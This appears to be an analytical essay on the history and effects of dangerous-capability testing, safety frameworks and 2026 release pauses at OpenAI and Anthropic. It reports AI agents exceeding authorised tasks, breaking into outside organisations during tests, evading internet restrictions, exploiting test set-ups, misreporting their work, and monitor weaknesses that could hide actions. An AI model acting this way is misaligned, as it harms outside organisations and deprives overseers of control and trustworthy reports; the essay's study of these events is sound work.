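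The paper also acknowledged that testing could do harm. A dataset for measuring a dangerous skill could help someone train a model in that skill, and people might trust a passed test too much. Barnes has since criticized the usual practice of testing only before a public release, because by then a company may already have built a dangerous model and be using it internally, and thieves could steal it.

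### How governments began testing

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to let insiders and outsiders test their models, and the agreed text listed biological, chemical and cyber risks, as well as the capacity of models to copy themselves. The inclusion of self-copying is the strongest sign of the safety community's influence on the list, because OpenAI had published the ARC Evals results four months earlier and few people outside the community were asking for such a test. Biological and cyber risks are weaker evidence, since security officials had their own reasons to want them there.

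When the British government announced a £100 million taskforce in April 2023, it talked a good deal about building up the country's own AI capabilities, but by the summer the taskforce was mainly about safety. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently published an essay warning of a race to "God-like AI". Its early partners included ARC Evals and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, says it was one of the taskforce's primary technical advisers on the science part of the summit that followed.

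That summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, opened with demonstrations by the taskforce. The governments present, including those of the United States and China, agreed that AI "poses significant risks". Britain turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of its own. A few months later, the British institute said in a progress report that it had begun testing advanced models for harmful capabilities before their release.

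Several people took the methods into government. Leung moved from OpenAI to the British institute and became its chief technology officer. She had worked for a year on what such tests should measure, and had helped organise the February workshop and co-written Shevlane's paper. Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on human feedback for language models, joined from DeepMind as research director. Christiano advised the British taskforce, and in April 2024 the American institute made him its head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests for abilities that might threaten national security.

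The speed of all this is evidence of the community's influence. It also makes the governments' adoption of testing weak evidence about whether testing was inevitable. Merton's argument from multiple discoveries applies only when people reach the same idea independently, and here the same few people were involved at each step.

### Other sources of the idea

Computer security had a much older tradition, called red-teaming, of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In 2018, Microsoft formed a team to red-team AI systems. The White House encouraged a similar exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, where about 2,200 people tried to make chatbots from eight developers misbehave, for instance by revealing a hidden credit-card number or making false political claims. Such exercises mostly test a model's safeguards. They only partly substitute for capability tests because they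 don't show what the model could do with the safeguards removed.

Security researchers had also measured how well machines could hack. In 2016 DARPA held a contest in which seven computer systems found and exploited flaws in one another's software without human help. Anyone who remembered the contest would eventually have tested whether a language model could do the same.

Biological and chemical risks had their own specialists. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment they had run for a Swiss conference on threats from new technology. They took software they used to steer drug designs away from toxicity and reversed it so that it favoured toxicity. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that they predicted would be more toxic. Something like the idea of a threshold came from export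 controls, because governments had long required licences for machine tools and computers above a stated level of performance.

Commercial benchmarking was also moving towards autonomy, because companies wanted models that could work unsupervised for hours and needed to measure progress. In October 2023 a group at Princeton published SWE-bench, which measures whether a model can fix real bugs in software, and AI developers were soon advertising their scores. Kinniment and colleagues used software that turns a model into an agent, and noted that other researchers had extensively explored software of this kind.

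### What would have existed anyway

Of the tests for dangerous capabilities, cyber tests were the most likely to have been developed without the AI safety community. The skills, contests and customers already existed. Meta, where the AI-risk sceptic Yann LeCun was then chief AI scientist, published a set of cybersecurity tests for language models in December 2023. This work wasn't clearly independent of the safety community, because Meta had signed the White House commitments five months earlier. Even so, without that community, large developers would probably have had serious cyber tests within about a year of when they did.

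Biological testing would probably have taken longer, perhaps one to three years. Biodefence specialists knew what to ask, but few of them were working with language models in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been the first large developers to report such tests, and they had the closest ties to the community. Anthropic hired an established biosecurity consultancy to help. In July 2024, 16 months after OpenAI's report on GPT-4, Meta reported testing whether its models helped people plan chemical and biological attacks. So the community mainly contributed by getting experts to work with the models early. Barnes left biology to other groups because they knew more about it, though she worried that they would ask a model a question only once and conclude too quickly that it couldn't help.

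Later adoption fits this ordering. By February 2025, METR's list of companies with published safety policies included Amazon, G42 (from the United Arab Emirates), Meta, Microsoft and xAI. xAI is a poor test because Elon Musk has long been interested in AI risk. The other four all covered cyber attacks and biological threats. Microsoft added advanced autonomy and Amazon added automated AI research, but Meta and G42 set no thresholds for either. If companies were just copying a standard list, more of them would probably have copied all of it. But companies had promised governments that they would have their policies ready by a summit in Paris, and most of these policies appeared within days of it. Their dates are therefore better evidence of government pressure than of when the companies would have acted alone.

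Chinese developers are a better comparison, as most had weaker ties to the community. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model gave many scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge but no results for biological, cyber or autonomy risks. China required safety assessments of public chatbots, but these dealt largely with prohibited content. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes METR's own tests of models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) adds Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. This suggests that a developer can reach or approach the frontier without feeling much need to publish tests for dangerous capabilities. It's weaker evidence about private testing, since a company may test without publishing the results.

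For autonomy, the likely delay depends on what is being tested. Measures of how long a model can work alone would have arrived within months, because companies wanted to sell that ability. But no customer wants a model that can rent its own servers and resist being shut down, and before 2023 hardly anyone outside the safety community was trying to measure whether models could do this. Developers might have ignored the question until an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's president gave written testimony about the attack to the US Senate that September. Such an incident would probably have persuaded companies to start testing, which puts the delay at three or four years. This estimate is rough, partly because the attack took place during a cyber test, and a world with less testing would have had different accidents.

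Testing for deception has a similar history. In 2017 researchers at Facebook noticed that negotiating programs had learned to feign interest in something worthless so that they could later concede it. They reported this as an interesting result, but nobody made testing for such behaviour a condition of releasing a model. Without people who expected AI systems to hide their intentions, researchers would still have kept finding this behaviour, but routine checks for it before release might have taken as long to introduce as checks for replication.

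Governments would probably have tested AI in some form even without the safety community. The American standards agency that housed the new institute had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, on instructions from Congress, and Britain had announced its taskforce before safety became the taskforce's main purpose. In 2025 both countries dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names but kept them testing for cyber and biological threats, so those tests evidently had supporters outside the safety community by then. Without that community, the institutes might have opened a year or two later and focused less on loss of control.

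## Whether dangerous-capability tests changed what was released

By mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were testing each major model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Between July 2025 and September 2026 these tests seem to have influenced five of the companies' public decisions. In three, OpenAI released the model at once or within weeks, with extra safeguards or with the riskiest features reserved for approved users. In the other two, Anthropic never put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, and OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra and released a later version instead. Testing also caused harm in this period, when some models under test broke into the computers of real organisations.

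### Two precautionary ratings

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two danger levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model counts as High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, became the first product OpenAI gave that rating. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent had reached the threshold. But earlier models had come close, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold without any one of them looking important.

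The scores were mixed. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent did no better than earlier models, although it and the earlier models all beat the average human score. It found fewer errors in laboratory protocols than the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave it ten very hard questions and it answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the agent. Seven outside experts thought the agent could greatly help people with some laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could still set them back by months. A company that wanted to call the model safe could have used these results to make a respectable case.

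OpenAI released the agent with the rating and the safeguards in place. One classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model checked whether each answer could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI set both to catch as much as possible, knowing they would block some harmless work. *Risky Business*, an assessment by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence.

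The tests on this model probably changed little. OpenAI had been preparing the safeguards for more than a year, and Anthropic had put similar protections, called ASL-3, on its strongest model two months earlier. As Fortune (2025) noted, companies were competing to build agents, which gave OpenAI a reason to have the safeguards ready in time. European rules for the largest models began to apply that August and would have pushed the company towards some assessment of biological risk. But no customer was asking for a second model to read every biology question. If nobody had been testing for this danger, OpenAI would probably have relied on training the model to refuse and banning people who misused it.

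In February 2026 OpenAI gave its first High rating for cyber attack, to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, which cover finding and exploiting flaws, doing so consistently, and completing a whole attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, though a scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts. OpenAI treated passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks were easier to attack than a well-defended real one. The model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, an outside security company.

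OpenAI again released the model with the new safeguards in place. Anyone who logged in could use its hacking skills by default, but people who often used the riskier ones had to prove their identity. The company also offered $10 million in credits to people working on cyber defence, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had already been planning as though each new model could reach High, so work on the safeguards predated this result. The result determined when they took effect, because the previous model had fallen short on consistency and so was not subject to them. Security concerns would probably have led OpenAI to similar controls within months, since its business customers do not want its models used to attack them.

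### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic went further and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release. It published the model's system card but gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. *Overview*, an independent summary of the system card, gives the model's success rate in a test of attacks on the Firefox browser as 84%, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4.6.

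This is the best evidence that a capability test has changed a release. Anthropic let its partners use the model only for cybersecurity, and its other reasons to start small don't explain that restriction. A large model uses a lot of computing power, and an exclusive launch is good publicity. A footnote in the card states explicitly that the decision did not come from the company's safety framework, and Anthropic formally assessed catastrophic risks as still low. The test result affected the release although it crossed no written threshold that required the company to hold the model back.

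Anthropic might well have made the same decision without the safety community's tests. Any competent security engineer who tried the model would have noticed what it could do, and the makers of the affected software would have asked for time to repair it. Anthropic said it made the decision to give them that time, and Willison (2026), an independent software developer, found this reason persuasive in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The community's influence is easier to see in Anthropic's willingness to give up sales of its best model, which many companies would have found harder.

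The restriction gave partners about two months to repair flaws. In June Anthropic offered a successor, Mythos 5, to selected partners and a version with extra safeguards, Fable 5, to paying customers, as *Behold Mythos!* describes. The value of the two months depends on how many flaws the partners repaired. The restriction did not reduce risks inside the company, where staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour.

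### GPT-6 Astra and the version that OpenAI shelved

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its Critical level for cyber attack. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests, and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The Critical level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and models that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal.

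By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence, described in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials run by experts, it also defeated the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI now rated the model Critical.

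Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra*, it promised all paying ChatGPT users access within days, but it kept the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. OpenAI had also trained Astra to resist attempts to talk it into helping with attacks. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of these attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

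The effects of Astra's test results are hard to separate from those of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for slowing down. The dates help a little. OpenAI paused some research immediately after the attack, before it had the Astra results, so the tests didn't cause that pause. It restricted Astra's internal use within a day of getting the results, and the limits on Astra's features match what the tests measured. Without the tests, OpenAI would probably still have tightened security for all its models, but it would have had less reason to limit Astra's cyber features in particular. Even with both the attack and the test results, OpenAI began the release only about four weeks after the first warning.

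OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, less than four weeks later. It based the decision on tests of how the model tends to behave rather than on dangerous-capability tests, which measure what a model can do. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was also less inclined to give up on difficult work, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its limits.

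OpenAI was also under other pressure to shelve the model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents due that week, and a motion by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Customers would also have objected to an assistant that misreports its own work. Ordinary quality control could therefore have led to the same decision, though perhaps a few weeks later and after complaints. OpenAI had corrected the flattering version of GPT-4o only after releasing it. But OpenAI also had reasons to release the new model, since Anthropic launched a rival on the day of the announcement and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin.

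OpenAI also gave up fairly little by this decision. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and it kept the underlying model for further training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Since OpenAI had planned GPT-6.1 for October, its customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an update. Some of that wait may be due to a separate pause in training, which ended on 1 October.

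### How much a test can settle

A hacking test can end in a working attack, which proves that the model has the ability. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test in biology, so developers rely on exam questions and expert opinion. This difference helps explain why OpenAI could state that Astra had reached Critical but could only take precautions with ChatGPT agent.

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial that tested more directly whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. They had 153 novices attempt a core sequence of laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and the rest with only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

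The trial was too small to show whether AI helps novices, so its result doesn't establish whether these models were safe or dangerous. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two success rates, which is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by four-fifths or nearly tripling it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling.

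The trial's results also came out seven months after OpenAI had to decide about ChatGPT agent. A developer that waited for this kind of evidence would always be deciding about a model it had already replaced. In practice, the decision therefore depends heavily on the burden of proof. Given the trial's results, a company that restricts a model unless it can rule out danger would do the opposite of one that releases a model unless someone proves it dangerous.

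Clear test results can conflict. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and the newer Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. But Mint reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, using a different simulation, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. Both findings may be right, since the set-ups differed. Someone who had seen only one of them would have misjudged how far Astra could be trusted.

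### When tests reached real systems

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents taking the hacking test joined in, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. None of the three had agreed to take part in a test.

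Testing directly caused these break-ins. Testers instruct models to attack, and they often switch off the models' safeguards. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the models were more dangerous to outsiders during the test than they would have been in public use.

But agents also overstepped their limits outside dangerous-capability tests. On 20 September an OpenAI research model got around internet restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Developers would have trained agents and used them for their own work anyway, so a company that ran no dangerous-capability tests would probably have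 had a similar accident eventually, perhaps with a stronger model. The attack also changed OpenAI's behaviour more than most test scores had. The company began monitoring all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of its stronger models. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI could have learned this without harming anyone. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex twice made progress in a simulated network by exploiting weaknesses in the test set-up instead of solving the problem as intended. OpenAI described both cases in the system card and repaired the weaknesses. After the July attack, OpenAI reproduced the dangerous behaviour in more than half of its simulated tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. A properly isolated test before July could probably have revealed the same behaviour. Most of the harm to outsiders therefore seems to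 have come from careless testing, and only a small part from the need to find out what the models would do.

Better isolation is hard to achieve. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

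## What developers' safety frameworks made companies do

Safety frameworks are meant to settle in advance how a developer will act on a bad result from a dangerous-capability test. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. The frameworks' one fairly clear success is Anthropic's filters against people using its models to make biological and chemical weapons. They did less to improve security. OpenAI and Anthropic paused work five times between July and September 2026, but a written threshold clearly caused only one of those pauses.

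### The first policy and how it spread

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer names the capabilities that its current safeguards could not handle and tests for early signs of them. If the signs appear before better safeguards are ready, the developer stops making its models more capable until those safeguards are in place. METR, then called ARC Evals, credited Paul Christiano with much of the design. It hoped that people who disagreed about AI risk could agree on this if-then commitment, since those who expected a disaster would get a halt once there was evidence of danger, and those who thought the worry premature would lose little unless that evidence appeared.

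METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent users from getting that help, or not deploy the model at all, even inside the company. It would also have to prevent anyone from stealing the model, or build no more models with that ability until it could.

Anthropic had published its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) a week earlier. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. A model that could substantially help someone make a weapon would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Its testing rules included new tests every three months and a safety margin large enough that a model trained at six times the scale would still fall short of the danger level.

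A year later Anthropic (2026) acknowledged some lapses on the web page where it records changes to the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left standard elicitation techniques out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between rounds of tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could measure it reliably. The same revision changed self-copying, METR's speciality, from a trigger for ASL-3 to a prompt for further tests. These changes had reasonable explanations, but Anthropic mostly closed the gaps between its practice and its policy by changing the policy.

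OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of the RSP's third version that its example encouraged both companies. That is hard to establish, because METR had been consulting several parties about the idea, and a Californian state senator and Britain's technology secretary were already discussing responsible scaling when METR's page came out. The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI might therefore have written a framework without Anthropic's example. METR's contribution looks harder to replace, because the if-then form came largely from METR and people close to it.

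Governments did more to spread frameworks beyond the first three companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to define the levels of risk they considered intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model they couldn't keep below those levels. The signatories included Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, which had few links to the safety community. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count only 12 companies with frameworks, including Anthropic, so some signatories never published one.

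The European rules of August 2025 would have pushed developers to write some kind of risk policy anyway, so METR and Anthropic probably brought these policies forward by two years at most. Their larger effect was on what the policies contained.

### Karnofsky's account of what changed at Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky wrote the most detailed account of what the RSP did inside Anthropic. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to companies, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. He published his account in February 2026, on the day Anthropic replaced the old RSP with a version whose development he had led. He therefore had reasons to say both that the original idea had worked and that the old version needed replacing. His account is most believable where it counts against him, such as when he doubts his earlier emphasis on preventing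 the theft of model weights.

Karnofsky described three goals for the frameworks. The first was to make companies hurry to meet safety standards, because missing a standard they had publicly linked to safety would be embarrassing. He also hoped that companies would try out practices that lawmakers could later require, and that the frameworks would produce more agreement about the risks. He said a voluntary pause in AI development had never been a main aim.

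His best evidence for the first goal concerns jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks about biological and chemical weapons better than they would have without something very like the RSP. Researchers prioritised a defence called Constitutional Classifiers largely because the RSP required strong resistance to jailbreaks under ASL-3.

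These classifiers are separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution. A language model generates many examples of each kind, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. One classifier checks each answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. In a test Anthropic published in early 2025, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed by about 24%, though later versions needed much less extra computing power.

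Much of the work was organisational. Engineers had to build the classifiers into each product and keep them fast, managers had to decide which customers deserved exemptions, and companies that resell Claude had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky says a public goal backed by the leadership helped get their cooperation. Anthropic also published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards. When staff later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

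OpenAI had a comparable filter two months after Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections, so Anthropic might have built one by late 2025 even without its framework. But OpenAI also had a framework with a biological threshold, so its record doesn't show what a company without one would have done. Customers weren't asking for filters this strong, so without any frameworks, companies might have taken another year or two to build them, or waited for a serious incident. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the filters deserved all the effort they received.

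The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reported that about 8% of employees worked on security or related areas, and that the policy's targets had helped the security team set priorities. Anthropic wrote this nearly two years before Karnofsky's retrospective, so hindsight did not shape it. But the company also expected the share to grow because its models were becoming more valuable to thieves, which would have been a reason to spend more on security even without the policy.

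Much of the ASL-3 effort went into limiting how fast data could leave the computers that hold the model weights. If the weights filled a terabyte and only a megabyte could leave each second, copying them would take more than 11 days, giving defenders time to notice. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it took effort away from duller improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

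Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it meant that even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. On 14 May 2025, eight days before switching on ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the danger in biology came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft by one of the few employees who could manage it. The argument is sensible, but a correction made so close to a deadline is hard to distinguish from a weakening of the standard. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met the lower standard even without the limits on data, which would mean that the best-known security measure to come out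 of the RSP wasn't needed to comply with it.

Anthropic's later behaviour also suggests that the old commitments weren't essential to its security work. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reported that from early April 2026 the company moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy. It did so a few weeks after dropping the stricter requirements for future models, and at about the time it decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview.

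Karnofsky is most critical of the RSP's levels beyond ASL-3, which people understood to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without a pause that might last years, or security so strict that it would have much the same effect. The goals were too remote to create urgency. They also put pressure on risk assessments, because declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have badly damaged the company. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure.

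On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic said publicly that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating the work of its junior researchers, but that this was becoming difficult to rule out and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. The new RSP then removed that threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for a year, so the decision did not begin with Opus 4.6. But a critic could fairly reply that by early 2025 people could already see which rules would soon become burdensome.

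### The grey zone

METR's design assumed that developers could tell when a model became dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because the company could no longer make a good enough case that the model's biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this range of uncertainty the grey zone.

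Suppose a company will use safeguards if it puts the chance that a model could seriously help a bioterrorist at 5% or higher, but governments will act only if the chance is above 80%. A model does well on some quick tests, and the estimate rises from 2% to 30%. The company now has to act, but it can't persuade anyone else to. Better tests are too slow to settle the question before the next model arrives, so a developer's estimates could stay between the two thresholds for several generations of models.

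This grey zone is manageable for a company's own safeguards, because the company can take precautions without being certain, as Anthropic did. It does much more damage to the hope that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. METR had suggested that companies could keep an escape clause in case reckless competitors would otherwise take the lead. To use it, a company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe and that the danger was immediate, which a company in the grey zone could not honestly say.

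Critics thought Anthropic had given up on persuasion too easily. One reader of the new policy argued that this was the time to tell governments that models were becoming dangerous and nobody could measure how dangerous, and that Anthropic could not expect agreement without a public act that required more sacrifice. Karnofsky thought that if Anthropic paused in the political climate of early 2026, it would look deluded and encourage its rivals. Neither view had been tested when they wrote.

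Another complaint was that the thresholds had always been vague. A defender of Anthropic asked whether anyone had proposed better ones at the time. One critic who worked on AI standards had come close in 2023, arguing that developers should state an acceptable probability of harm, as American nuclear regulators do when they limit core damage to once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A number would not have removed the grey zone, because nobody could estimate the probability for a language model. But the critic also held that in risk management "we don't know" counts as a failure. On that principle, a developer in the grey zone would have to stop, a far stricter requirement than anything Anthropic had promised.

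### Version 3.0 and the commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and grade itself against a public list of safety goals called a Roadmap. It made security against state-backed theft a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

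Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. It will delay if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain catastrophic risk and that its own safeguards are worse. Either condition would be hard to establish because companies know little about one another's unreleased models.

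Karnofsky describes the old commitment to pause as implied, and points out that Anthropic always allowed itself an exception. Williams and Freund trace how that exception grew. The first Responsible Scaling Policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. But in May 2024 Anthropic had written that it would "commit to pause training or deployment if necessary", so people were right to read this as a promise.

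The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken its promises and that others had relied on them. He still preferred an early admission to a quiet change once a rule began to hurt the company. He thought people's anger at broken promises had made the promises binding, so it made little sense for Karnofsky to treat that anger as a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz also saw a tension in Karnofsky's case for the new version. If lawmakers mostly require what companies have already agreed to do, fewer commitments give them less to require. Karnofsky's answer depends on the Roadmap leading to more safeguards in practice, which lawmakers could then copy.

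Williams and Freund, who published their assessment with the research institute GovAI, began with a negative view and became more positive. They thought Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly, and they preferred the last option. They were glad that Risk Reports would cover some models used only inside the company. They worried mainly that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that rivals would use the change as an excuse, and that the company would still be assessing itself. They suggested additional promises that would have demanded little of Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

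They were also less troubled than other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If they were right, dropping the commitment changed little about what the company would do, but the commitment had never been worth much.

Anthropic has since answered some of the criticism. In Version 3.1, it states explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.2 lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals, though one was only to launch some ambitious security research projects. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fifth version in under five months. Such frequent changes make it easier to correct mistakes, but harder for outsiders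 to hold the company to any one version.

### What triggered the pauses of 2026

In his retrospective, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or significantly slow down on its own because of a safety framework. Within six months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work.

| Company and date | What it paused | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Attack on Hugging Face |
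| OpenAI, 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Written threshold |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, for two weeks | Disputed, probably both |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Cyber tests of unreleased models, and some training for several weeks | Unauthorised actions by Claude models |
| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use by its most capable models | An agent that got around internet restrictions |

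The Astra decision is the best example of a framework working as METR intended. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing development as its framework required, and that Astra had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that the model had reached the Critical level. The attack may have made managers more willing to follow the rule, but the rule determined which model they restricted.

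OpenAI gave conflicting explanations for the measures it announced on 18 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* quotes Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, telling reporters that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another such incident.

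The announcement cited both the attack and Astra's possible rating, and each led OpenAI to stop some of its work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI responded to the attack by halting the kinds of work that could have led to another escape, then restored a more secure way of running code. It applied its strictest controls to Astra and other cyber work, and much of the Astra work stayed paused until it could meet them. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

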